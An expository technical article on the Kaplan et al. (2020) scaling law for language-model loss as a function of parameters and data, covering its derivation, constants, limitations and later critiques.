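# The Kaplan et al. (2020) formula for language-model loss as a function of parameters and data

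## Loss, parameters, data and power laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates the error of a neural network to its size, the amount of its training data, or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit such formulas to many small training runs and use them to forecast the results of large ones, which are too expensive for trial and error. One of the best-known examples comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). It uses four constants to give the error L of a language model from its number of parameters N and amount of training data D. Other groups have since tested the formula, replaced it and revived parts of it.

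### From a probability to a loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the prediction step with the words "So long and thanks for". Their toy model has a vocabulary of four words and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The next word in the text is "all", so the loss on this token is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been −ln 0.08 = 2.53. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

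The average of this quantity over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it), with the sum running over T tokens.

A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats per token. A loss of 2.4 nats is equivalent, on average, to choosing among about e^2.4, or 11, equally likely tokens. Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, because a longer token carries more text and is harder to predict. Some studies therefore give the loss in bits per byte of text. Nearly all studies focus on the test loss, which is the loss on text held out of training. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens.

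### Parameters and training compute

The parameters of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, most of them entries in large matrices. Some belong to the embeddings, tables that turn each token (and in some models each position in the text) into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because models of different depths then fell on a single curve. Many later studies count them, and for small models this changes N a great deal. Embeddings make up 53 percent of a 23-million-parameter model but only 15 percent of a 361-million-parameter one in the experiments by Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*

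Training runs in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of text, calculates the loss, works out in which direction each parameter should move to lower it, and moves all of them slightly. Calculating the predictions takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, hence 2N operations. Working out the directions takes about twice as many. Together that makes 6N operations per token, so the training compute C of a whole run is roughly

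C ≈ 6 × N × tokens processed.

The rule works reasonably well on large models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 operations for this training run. They had aimed to match the compute of Gopher, an earlier model that they say used 5.76 × 10^23 operations. For Gopher itself (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23, about 12 percent too low.

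The 6N estimate fails for very long texts, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers. The models are transformers, which relate each token to the ones before it through an operation called attention, and 6N omits the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. By the operation counts in the 2020 paper, that part adds about 5 percent for a model 1,600 units wide reading 1,024 tokens at a time. For the same model at 128,000 tokens, it would require nearly seven times as much computation as everything 6N covers.

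### Repeated data, overfitting and two meanings of D

Once a run goes beyond one epoch, or one pass through the training set, "the amount of data" can mean either the number of unique tokens in the training set or the number of tokens seen, which counts repeats. Chai and Xiong write U for unique tokens and R for epochs, so the number of tokens seen is RU and compute is 6NRU. Four epochs over one billion unique tokens take as much compute as one epoch over four billion, but provide only a quarter as much unique text.

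Repeating the training data helps at first, but after enough passes a model starts to fit peculiarities of its training set that do not recur in other text. The training loss keeps falling while the test loss levels off and then rises, which is called overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, deliberately caused overfitting by training models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens. More epochs first lowered the held-out loss and then raised it. Adding parameters eventually raised it too, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even though the group had tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each. With much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, the loss again fell steadily with model size. The point at which overfitting begins therefore depends on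 the training recipe as well as on N and D.

Early stopping is the simplest defence against overfitting. The experimenter tracks the loss on held-out text and ends the run when it stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues did this when they trained on small subsets of their data. In their formula, D is the number of unique tokens in the subset, regardless of how many passes the model made over it. A model could make well over one pass, since their standard run of 250,000 steps, at about 524,000 tokens per step, processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six times the size of the full dataset.

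Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, use D for tokens seen. Their runs always used fewer tokens than the corpus held, so every token was new and the number of tokens seen equaled the number of unique tokens. For the same reason, they could use the training loss as an estimate of the test loss. The two counts differ once a run begins a second epoch. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to single-epoch runs and then applied it to runs with many epochs, using tokens seen as D. The predicted losses were too low, and the error grew with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique data. A comparison between two formulas can therefore go wrong if D means different things in them. This problem is also becoming more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text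 grows by about 3 percent a year while training compute grows fourfold.

### Power laws

One quantity follows a power law in another when it is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. For models with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues found

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, with α = 0.076 and N_c = 8.8 × 10^13.

The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. N_c sets the height of the curve and depends on the choice of tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

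ln L = α ln N_c − α ln N,

which is the equation of a straight line in ln N with slope −α. Hence the usual way to draw a scaling law, on axes where equal distances stand for equal factors.

Because the line is straight, multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. The exponent is 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 = 0.95, whether the model grows from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. Ten times the parameters multiply it by 0.84. The fit gives a loss of 2.83 nats per token at 100 million parameters and 2.38 at one billion. With an exponent this small, halving the loss would take about 9,100 times as many parameters.

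Li and colleagues count 45 out of 51 papers in this field that use a power law to describe their trends. But many other smooth curves also look straight on logarithmic axes if the range is short, so the width of the measured range matters. The 2020 experiments covered six orders of magnitude for N and only a little over two for D.

### How a floor bends the line

The loss of a language model cannot fall toward zero as N grows, as a pure power law does, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that "all", "the", "your" and "that" follow "So long and thanks for" with frequencies of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A model with exactly those probabilities still has an average loss of 1.21 nats. This is the entropy of the next word, the lowest average loss any model can reach. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.25 averages 1.39 nats. The extra 0.17 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,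 the part of the loss that comes from having the wrong probabilities. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. As training succeeds, the loss therefore falls toward the entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out for contexts of each length.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, built this into the scaling law by adding a constant:

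L(x) = E + (x_0/x)^α,

where x can be parameters, data or compute. E is the floor, or irreducible loss. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. They read E as the entropy of the data and the reducible loss as the KL divergence, which is right only if an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would match the data exactly.

The table compares two invented series of models that both start at a loss of 3 nats. The first has no floor. The second has a floor of 1.5 nats, and its reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in N, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.30.

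| Parameters | Loss, no floor, α = 0.076 | Factor | Loss, floor of 1.5, α = 0.30 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.00 | | 3.00 | |
| 100 million | 2.52 | 0.84 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 billion | 2.11 | 0.84 | 1.88 | 0.83 |
| 10 billion | 1.77 | 0.84 | 1.69 | 0.90 |
| 100 billion | 1.49 | 0.84 | 1.59 | 0.94 |

On logarithmic axes, the first series is a straight line. The second starts steeper and then flattens, with a slope of −α(L − E)/L at each point. A straight line fitted to the second series only between 100 million and 10 billion parameters would give an exponent of about 0.06, a fifth of the true value.

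Real fits show the same effect. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) examines six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor cut the fitted exponent nearly in half and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. Exponents fitted with and without a floor are therefore not comparable. Subtracting a guessed floor and fitting a line to the rest is also unsafe, because even a small error in E is large relative to the reducible loss where that loss is smallest.

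Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to have a floor, but left it out of their formula because they saw no sign that their models were approaching it. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues still could not obtain a meaningful value for language. Estimates since then depend heavily on the setting, and also on the formula fitted. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes, compared with 0.638 for the best model measured there, Kimi-K2-Base. For models of programming code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a substantial floor from one formula and a floor close to zero from another. It suggests that the low value may suit models with long contexts, since more context leaves less uncertainty about the next token. A floor above zero is hard to doubt for ordinary text, but its fitted value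 is much less trustworthy.

### Why one curve is not enough

The curve relating loss to the number of parameters, N, holds only when data are ample. Kaplan and colleagues measured it by training on their full dataset until the loss had nearly stopped improving. Their curve relating loss to dataset size, D, is a power law with exponent 0.095 and holds only when the model is large enough. They measured it by training a single design of about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes.

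For a model with 100 million parameters trained on one billion unique tokens, the first curve gives a loss of 2.83 nats and the second gives 2.82. The model is short of both parameters and data, so its loss should be higher than either figure. The two curves are not enough to work out how much higher, or whether a larger model or more text would help more. That depends on the interaction between parameters and data, which is how much the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data.

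A joint formula L(N,D) should reduce to the curve in N when data are unlimited and to the curve in D when parameters are unlimited. Many formulas meet both conditions but give different losses when both are limited. Kaplan and colleagues added a term for limited parameters to a term for limited data, then raised the sum to a power. Hoffmann and colleagues used a sum of three separate terms, one for parameters, one for data and a constant for the minimum loss.

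Power laws relating loss to dataset size were known before 2020. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found them in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents between 0.06 and 0.09 for language models. They picked the best model size for each dataset size, so their main curves show how loss varies with dataset size alone. They also saw that the curve for a translation model of fixed size flattens toward a constant as the model runs out of capacity.

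## The 2020 experiment and the formula fitted to it

To find out how parameters and data together affect loss, Kaplan and colleagues had to train models limited by both. They trained small and large models on subsets of very different sizes from one collection of web text, then fitted a single formula to the test losses.

The collection, WebText2, contains pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, the site's score for approval by other users. The threshold served as a rough sign that people had found a page interesting or useful. The collection covers links posted through October 2018 and has 20.3 million documents, or 96 GB of text. About 22 billion tokens remained for training after the test text was set aside. The smallest training subset was 1,024 times smaller, at about 21 million tokens.

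### One number for the size of a model

A transformer is a stack of layers that pass along a list of numbers for every token. The length of that list is the model's width. With the usual proportions, the parameters outside the embeddings come to

N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

The smallest model in the joint experiment had 2 layers and a width of 128, which makes about 393,000 parameters. The largest had 36 layers and a width of 1,280, which makes 708 million.

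N alone can describe a network only if the network's shape has little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by varying the shape while holding N fixed, and the loss changed by a few percent at most over a wide range of shapes. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of that of a model with 48 much narrower layers. Still, with an exponent of 0.076, it takes almost 50 percent more parameters to lower the loss by 3 percent.

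Leaving out embeddings matters more. Each model in this experiment needed a list of numbers for each of 50,257 tokens and each of 1,024 positions. These lists hold 6.6 million numbers in the smallest model, nearly 17 times N, but add only 9 percent to N in the 708-million-parameter model.

A model with 2 layers and a width of 512 and a model with 6 layers and a width of 296 both have about 6.3 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the 2020 trend predicts about the same loss for both. With embeddings, the first has 32.5 million parameters and the second 21.5 million. On a plot of loss against total parameters, the shallower model would seem to need more parameters to reach the same loss, and depth would seem to matter independently of parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues saw this pattern when they counted embeddings. It disappeared when they excluded them, except for models with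 fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions.

Leaving embeddings out of N gave a cleaner curve but also changed it. When Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to another group's models with and without embeddings in N, the results differed substantially, and the gap grew with model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the later dispute over compute allocation to leaving out embeddings at small scale. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues name a related omission as one of three causes of the discrepancy: the computation in the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The constants of the 2020 formula work only if N is counted as it was in 2020, without embeddings. Using a small model's total parameter count gives a predicted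 loss that is much too low.

### Training until the test loss stops falling

All runs in the joint experiment used 10 percent dropout, which switches off a random tenth of a layer's outputs at each training step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, normally rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that other schedules gave about the same final loss, provided the rate was neither too small nor reduced too early.

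Because of early stopping, L(N,D) is the best test loss that a model of size N reached on D unique tokens. Kaplan's group picked the stopping point using the test set, which makes the losses slightly too low, but with 660 million test tokens the effect must be tiny. Chance has a larger effect, since they estimated that runs differing only in their random seed end about 0.02 nats apart. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 nats between a prediction and a measurement is therefore not meaningful.

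With ample data, the loss followed a power law in N. On a small subset of the data, the loss stopped improving once models reached a certain size. The formula had to describe both cases and those in between.

### The two separate curves

Before fitting the joint formula, Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the power law L(N) for parameters, whose exponent of 0.076 they call α_N, and a similar one for data:

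L(D) = (D_c/D)^α_D, with α_D = 0.095 and D_c = 5.4 × 10^13 tokens.

Doubling the number of unique tokens multiplies the loss by 0.94, and ten times the tokens multiply it by 0.80.

All the measurements behind the data curve come from the 708-million-parameter model, which limits how far the curve can be extended. At the full 22 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.10. The parameter curve, measured on those same 22 billion tokens, gives 2.44 for a model of this size, and a single run cannot have both losses. The data curve describes a hypothetical model large enough for any dataset, which a real model approximates only on the smaller subsets.

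### The joint formula and its constants

The formula that combines the two curves is

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

The term with N measures the shortage of parameters and the term with D the shortage of data. The formula adds the two shortages and then raises the sum to a small power, which turns it into a loss. (Readers who look it up in the survey by Li and colleagues will find both fractions upside down, as N/N_c and D/D_c. In that form the loss would rise with size.)

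Kaplan and colleagues fitted all four constants again, this time to the runs that varied N and D together:

| Fit | α_N | α_D | N_c | D_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curves | 0.076 | 0.095 | 8.8 × 10^13 | 5.4 × 10^13 |
| Joint formula | 0.076 | 0.103 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 |

For a model with 100 million parameters and one billion unique tokens, the separate curves gave 2.83 and 2.82 nats but did not show how much higher the true loss would be. In the joint formula, the parameter term is 640,000^0.738, or about 19,200, and the data term is 18,000. They add up to 37,200, and 37,200^0.103 gives a loss of 2.96 nats. Doubling the data would reduce the loss slightly more than doubling the parameters, to 2.87 rather than 2.89.

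In the formula, increasing model size lowers the loss more when there is more training data. With one billion tokens, going from 100 million to 200 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.07 nats. With ten billion tokens, the same increase lowers it by 0.13 nats, nearly twice as much. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is negative for every N and D because the outer exponent α_D lies between 0 and 1.

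No constant in the formula separately controls the strength of this interaction. Two of the four constants describe the curve for parameters and two the curve for data, and together these curves determine the loss for any combination of parameters and data. This keeps the formula economical, but it also implies the strong claim that the slope of the data curve equals the exponent governing how the two shortages combine. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a coupled law that uses a separate constant for that exponent.

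Kaplan and colleagues chose this formula to meet three requirements. It had to allow for a change of tokenizer, which rescales the loss. It had to reduce to the curve for parameters alone as data grew without limit, and to the curve for data alone as parameters did. It also had to have a series expansion in whole powers of 1/D.

### A new tokenizer should only rescale the loss

Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues expected that changing the vocabulary or tokenizer would multiply all losses by about the same factor, and they wanted a formula that could account for this factor by changing only its constants.

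Suppose all losses go up by 10 percent. The outer exponent is 0.103, so the sum inside the brackets has to grow by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.103), or 2.5. Both terms must grow by that much. The data term is proportional to D_c, so D_c grows by a factor of 2.5. The parameter term contains N_c to the power 0.74, so N_c has to grow by more, a factor of 1.1^(1/0.076), or 3.5. The exponents α_N and α_D stay the same. (If the tokens are 10 percent longer, the same text also contains fewer of them, and with D in the new tokens the factor for D_c is 2.3.)

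A modest difference in how text is split into tokens therefore changes both constants severalfold, which is why Kaplan and colleagues said that neither has any fundamental meaning. D_c should not be read as an amount of text that language models need, or compared between studies with different vocabularies. The constants also depend on context length, because the reported loss is an average over contexts of 1,024 tokens, and tokens late in a context are easier to predict than early ones.

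This property does little to help choose between formulas. A plain sum of terms also has it, since one can multiply every term by 1.1.

### Each shortage alone should give its own curve

It takes one line each to check that the joint formula reduces to the two separate curves. As D grows without bound, D_c/D goes to zero and

L → [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D)]^α_D = (N_c/N)^α_N,

because the exponents multiply and α_D cancels. This is the reason for the odd-looking ratio α_N/α_D inside the brackets. As N grows without bound, the parameter term goes to zero instead and

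L → (D_c/D)^α_D.

The argument for these limits assumes early stopping, with every run ending at its best point, and equally good training for all models. Then a larger model should never do worse than a smaller one, and no model trained on a finite dataset should reach the entropy of text, however large the model is. Accordingly, the formula's loss always falls as N rises, so it cannot describe the overfitting experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one on the same data. The formula does not cover training recipes with too little regularization (the general name for measures against overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay).

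The refitted constants look like a problem here. If the joint formula reduces to the separate curves, why did D_c drop to a third of its earlier value, and α_D rise from 0.095 to 0.103? The losses themselves give most of the answer:

| Unique tokens | Separate data curve | Joint formula, 708 million parameters | Joint formula, unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
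| 1 billion | 2.82 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| 22 billion | 2.10 | 2.42 | 2.00 |

At one billion tokens, the separate curve gives a loss of 2.82, and the joint formula gives 2.81 for the 708-million-parameter model that Kaplan's group used to measure that curve. The difference is well within the noise. The joint formula gives a clearly lower value, 2.74, only for an infinitely large model. The group fitted the separate curve as if the 708-million-parameter model were infinitely large. In the joint formula, part of that model's loss comes from a shortage of parameters, and this part grows with the dataset, so the data curve that remains is steeper.

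D_c exaggerates the difference. It is the number of tokens at which the data curve would reach a loss of 1 nat, which in the joint fit is about 800 times the size of the full dataset. With so much extrapolation, a slight change in slope changes D_c a lot. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that N_c and D_c become hard to estimate separately when all runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The 2020 experiment avoided this problem by varying model size and dataset size independently.

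The curve for parameters also shifted. With unlimited data, the joint formula gives losses 2.4 percent lower than the separate curve at every model size. This is partly because the separate curve comes from runs on 22 billion tokens, not unlimited data. The difference in data explains most of the gap at 708 million parameters, where the separate curve gives 2.44 and the joint formula gives 2.42 at 22 billion tokens and 2.38 with unlimited data. But it explains little at 100 million parameters, where the joint formula still gives 2.77 at 22 billion tokens, compared with 2.83 from the separate curve. Kaplan and colleagues describe the changes in the constants as very slight and attribute them to fitting the whole formula at once.

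### A series in whole powers of 1/D

Many formulas allow rescaling and have the correct limits. Kaplan and colleagues chose theirs because they also wanted the loss to be analytic at D = ∞, which means that for large D it can be written as a constant plus a multiple of 1/D, plus a multiple of 1/D², and so on.

To see that the formula has such a series, write a for the parameter term (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D), which does not change with D. Then

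L = (a + D_c/D)^α_D = a^α_D × [1 + D_c/(aD)]^α_D.

The factor a^α_D is the loss with unlimited data. When D_c/D is smaller than a, the binomial series turns the rest into

1 + α_D × D_c/(aD) − ½ α_D(1 − α_D) × [D_c/(aD)]² + …,

which contains only whole powers of 1/D. The leading correction is proportional to 1/D, so ten times the data should leave a tenth of the excess loss. For a model with 100 million parameters, the formula puts the excess at 0.026 nats with 10 billion tokens and 0.003 with 100 billion. If the formula were simply the sum of the two separate power laws, the data term would fall by only 21 percent for every tenfold increase.

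The reasoning behind this is statistical. A model overfits because its training set is a random sample, and the variance of an average over a sample of size D shrinks as 1/D. If the loss responds smoothly to these small random variations, the damage from overfitting should also shrink as 1/D. A series in whole powers of 1/D could also start at 1/D², but the variance argument implies that it starts at 1/D.

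This is also where the formula stops treating N and D alike. Inside the brackets, D has an exponent of exactly 1, while N has an exponent of 0.74. A similar series in whole powers of 1/N would need an exponent of 1 there as well, and that would force α_N to equal α_D, against fitted values of 0.076 and 0.103. In a footnote, Kaplan and colleagues give a symmetric alternative:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^α_N + (D_c/D)^α_D]^β.

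Swapping parameters and data, along with their constants, leaves this formula unchanged, but the symbols α_N and α_D have new meanings. With unlimited data, the loss now falls as N to the power −α_N × β, so the slopes of the separate curves are α_N × β and α_D × β. The new constant β can be varied to set how strongly shortages of parameters and data interact. The 2020 formula is the special case in which the exponent on D inside the brackets equals 1. Kaplan's group rejected the more general formula because, for other values of that exponent, the series generally runs in fractional powers of 1/D, and because it has five constants to fit instead of four.

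Kaplan et al. called the 1/D requirement speculative and its theoretical support significantly weaker than that for the other two requirements. The argument from variance assumes that the finite dataset is the main source of error, but finite batches and imperfect optimization also add error. They wrote that without experimental evidence they would not be very confident that the argument applies. They considered the formula's good fit to the data its best justification. Later work supplied theoretical models that produce a 1/D term.

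The good fit is weaker evidence for the 1/D term than it may seem. Kaplan and colleagues report no fit of the symmetric formula to the same runs, so we don't know whether it would have done worse. The 1/D behaviour also concerns models with plenty of data, where the excess loss is hardest to measure. The 0.026 nats in the example above are barely more than the difference between two random seeds. The runs could show that parameters and data interact roughly as the formula describes, but they were poorly suited to distinguishing an exponent of 1 on D from, say, 0.8.

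Droppo and Elibol (2021) did leave that exponent free and got a different value. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, they fitted a version of the symmetric formula that includes a floor to 21 transformers trained on between 134 and 23,000 hours of speech. Their constants imply an exponent of about 1.4 on the data term and 1.2 on the parameter term. This does not refute the 2020 choice for language, because the models were trained on speech and their loss is not a cross-entropy. But Kaplan's group had conjectured that their formula might carry over to other generative models, and the exponent of 1 did not carry over to these. The coupled law of Videau and colleagues also has the shape of the footnote's formula, with a floor added.

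### Where the formula falls short

Kaplan and colleagues call the fit excellent except for the runs on the smallest dataset. That dataset has about 21 million tokens, so one pass through it takes only 40 training steps, and overfitting begins very early. They suggested that such a small dataset may follow different rules, and acknowledged that they had not studied small datasets thoroughly. The formula may therefore be less reliable where text is scarce.

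The fixed dropout rate raises a similar doubt. A small dataset needs stronger regularization than a large one, but the rate stayed at 10 percent throughout. Better tuning would probably have lowered the losses most on small subsets and flattened the data curve. Kaplan's group warned that better regularization or data augmentation (making altered copies of the training text) could change their results qualitatively as well as quantitatively. The values of α_D and D_c therefore depend on the training recipe as well as on the language being modeled.

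The formula also has no floor, so the loss it predicts falls toward zero as N and D grow together. Droppo and Elibol considered the floor negligible for language models, and a formula without one did fit over the range of the 2020 runs. But Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their own trends contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. The loss they predicted for the best use of a growing compute budget eventually drops below the minimum that L(D) implies for the amount of data such training would use. They placed the crossing near 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, though these numbers are uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. They speculated that 1.7 nats might roughly estimate the entropy of text. The joint formula gives 1.46 nats for a model and dataset of that size, and lower values for larger ones.

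Such sizes were remote in 2020 but no longer so two years later, when Chinchilla had about 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in the joint experiment and trained on more than 60 times as many tokens as WebText2 contained. One cannot tell from the fit alone how far to trust it beyond its range. Kaplan's group conceded that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to say when the laws would hold. They called the dependence on D for very large models "mysterious".

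Others also cannot check the fit on the original measurements. In their survey, Li and colleagues found no training code, analysis code, saved models or table of losses for the 2020 paper. They also found no statement of the algorithm used to fit the constants, the measure of error it minimized, or its starting values. This was normal for the field, as only 17 of the 51 papers in the survey provide losses or saved models. A simple test would be to fit the footnote's symmetric formula to the same runs and compare the errors, but anyone attempting it would have to read the points off the published plots or train new models.

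## One rescaled variable: how the formula predicts overfitting and data needs

The 2020 formula takes two inputs, parameters and unique tokens, but the damage from having too little text depends on a single number calculated from them. Physicists call such a relationship a scaling function. Writing the formula in terms of that number shows how much text a model of any size needs to avoid overfitting, and also reveals a conflict with another trend in the same paper.

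### Scaling functions in physics

In *Dynamics of the Surface Growth Resulted from Sedimentation of Spheres*, Sardari, Safari and Maleki (2024) poured plastic beads half a millimetre wide into a thin tank of ethanol and photographed the upper edge of the heap as it grew. Such an edge starts flat and becomes rougher. Its roughness w is the standard deviation of its height. In the standard account, w at first grows in proportion to t^g, where t is time. *Universality issues in surface kinetic roughening of thin solid films* explains that this growth lasts only while the distance over which heights are correlated is shorter than the surface. After that, w stays at a value proportional to s^r, where s is the length of the surface.

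The two power laws meet when t^g is about equal to s^r, which happens at a time proportional to s^(r/g). A single equation covers both:

w(s,t) = s^r × f(t/s^(r/g)).

The scaling function f takes a single input, even though w depends on both the length s and the time t. For small inputs f rises as a power of the input, and for large inputs it is constant. A widely used theory of surface growth gives r = 1/2 and g = 1/3 for an edge like this, so a surface four times as long ends up twice as rough and takes eight times as long to reach its final roughness. If one plots w/s^(1/2) against t/s^(3/2), the curves for surfaces of all lengths coincide, which physicists call a data collapse.

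Real data can fail this test. Sardari and colleagues got the best overlap in their experiment with r = 0.29, but a direct measurement of the same surfaces gave r = 0.53. Their simulated surfaces collapsed only partly onto one curve. They concluded that the equation may not apply to their beads.

The 2020 formula is a scaling function in the strict sense, meaning that some rescaling brings measurements at many sizes onto a single curve in one variable. People in machine learning sometimes use the term loosely for any formula that predicts loss from model size or dataset size.

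### Factoring the formula

Taking the parameter term out of the brackets gives

L(N,D) = L(N,∞) × (1 + x)^α_D, with x = (N/N_c)^(α_N/α_D) × D_c/D.

Here L(N,∞) = (N_c/N)^α_N is the loss with unlimited text, and x is the data term of the original formula divided by its parameter term. It compares the model's shortage of data with its shortage of parameters. For 100 million parameters and one billion unique tokens, the data term was 18,000 and the parameter term was 19,200, so x is 0.94 and the factor (1 + x)^0.103 is 1.07. The loss is therefore 7 percent above the 2.76 nats that the same model would reach with unlimited text, which gives the 2.96 nats found before.

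When x is small, (1 + x)^α_D is close to 1 + α_D × x. The penalty for limited data is then about a tenth of x, and it halves when the data double. When x is large, the factor is close to x^α_D. Multiplying this by L(N,∞) cancels N and N_c and leaves only the data curve. A larger model then barely lowers the loss.

| x | Loss above the unlimited-data value | Loss above the unlimited-parameter value |
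|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 28% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 61% | 0.1% |

The transition is gradual. For a model of fixed size, the dataset has to shrink by a factor of 100, raising x from 0.1 to 10, to move the loss from within 1 percent of the parameter curve to within 1 percent of the data curve.

Many pairs of N and D share the same x. If N grows by a factor b and D by a factor b^(α_N/α_D), x does not change, and both terms in the original brackets shrink by b^(−α_N/α_D). Raising their sum to the power α_D gives

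L(bN, b^(α_N/α_D) × D) = b^(−α_N) × L(N,D).

With b = 8, the model with 100 million parameters and one billion tokens scales up to 800 million parameters and 4.6 billion tokens. The larger model's loss is 8^−0.076 = 0.854 times the smaller model's, or 2.52 nats. This calculation uses the two exponents and one known loss, and does not require N_c or D_c. A curve measured on small models therefore predicts the curve for larger ones, provided the exponents hold.

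Comparing N with D directly therefore also cannot show which resource is scarce. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) point out that N should be compared with D^(α_D/α_N). They describe a way of growing models and datasets together that keeps the two terms in the brackets equal, and so holds x at 1.

If the loss has a floor, the symmetry breaks for the total loss, because only the reducible loss above the floor can shrink by the factor b^(−α_N). Anyone testing for a collapse close to the floor has to subtract it first, and an error in its estimated value could hide a real collapse or produce a false one.

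### The overfitting curves of 2020

The scaling-function reading follows from the algebra. What Kaplan and colleagues themselves showed was a plot of overfitting, which they defined as the fraction by which the loss exceeds its unlimited-data value:

L(N,D)/L(N,∞) − 1.

Kaplan et al. plotted this fraction against N^(α_N/α_D)/D, which is proportional to x. Points from datasets of different sizes fell close to the single curve (1 + x)^α_D − 1. They concluded that overfitting depends "predominantly" on this ratio.

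The values of x in the test, calculated from the fitted constants, ranged from about 0.0007 for the smallest model on the full dataset to nearly 190 for the largest model on the smallest subset, which had 21 million tokens. The highest values are the least reliable because they come from that subset, on which the formula fit poorly.

Kaplan's group could not train on unlimited text, so they used the loss on the full 22 billion tokens as L(N,∞), which also introduces a small bias for the largest models. They saw no overfitting with that much data except in the very largest models. By the formula, the 708-million-parameter model's loss on 22 billion tokens is 1.7 percent above its unlimited-data loss, so the plot would understate its overfitting by about that much.

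The collapse supports the ratio of the exponents, but it does not single out this particular formula. Sous and Winer (2026) give the general argument in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*. If the loss is a function of N^−α_N and D^−α_D, and doubling both doubles the loss, then the loss multiplied by N^α_N depends only on the ratio D^α_D/N^α_N. This holds for the sum of the two quantities, for the larger of the two, and for the symmetric formula in the 2020 footnote. Choosing among these formulas requires looking at the shape of the curve, especially around x = 1.

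The shape of the common curve can differ a great deal. Sous and Winer computed losses for a simplified linear model trained on inputs in which most features are usually absent. In their example, the loss falls as N^−2.3 when parameters are scarce and as D^−1.15 when data are scarce, and the rescaled losses collapse onto one curve. But that curve has a sharp peak in the middle, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. The test loss falls, rises to the peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The factor (1 + x)^α_D has no peak. The training recipe may explain the difference, since Kaplan's group used early stopping and regularization, which smooth the peak away. The group reported seeing no double-descent transition.

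*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses a similar name for a different result. It rescales whole learning curves, which record the loss over the course of training, so that models of different sizes follow one curve. This collapse concerns progress through a training run and does not test how N and D jointly determine the early-stopped loss.

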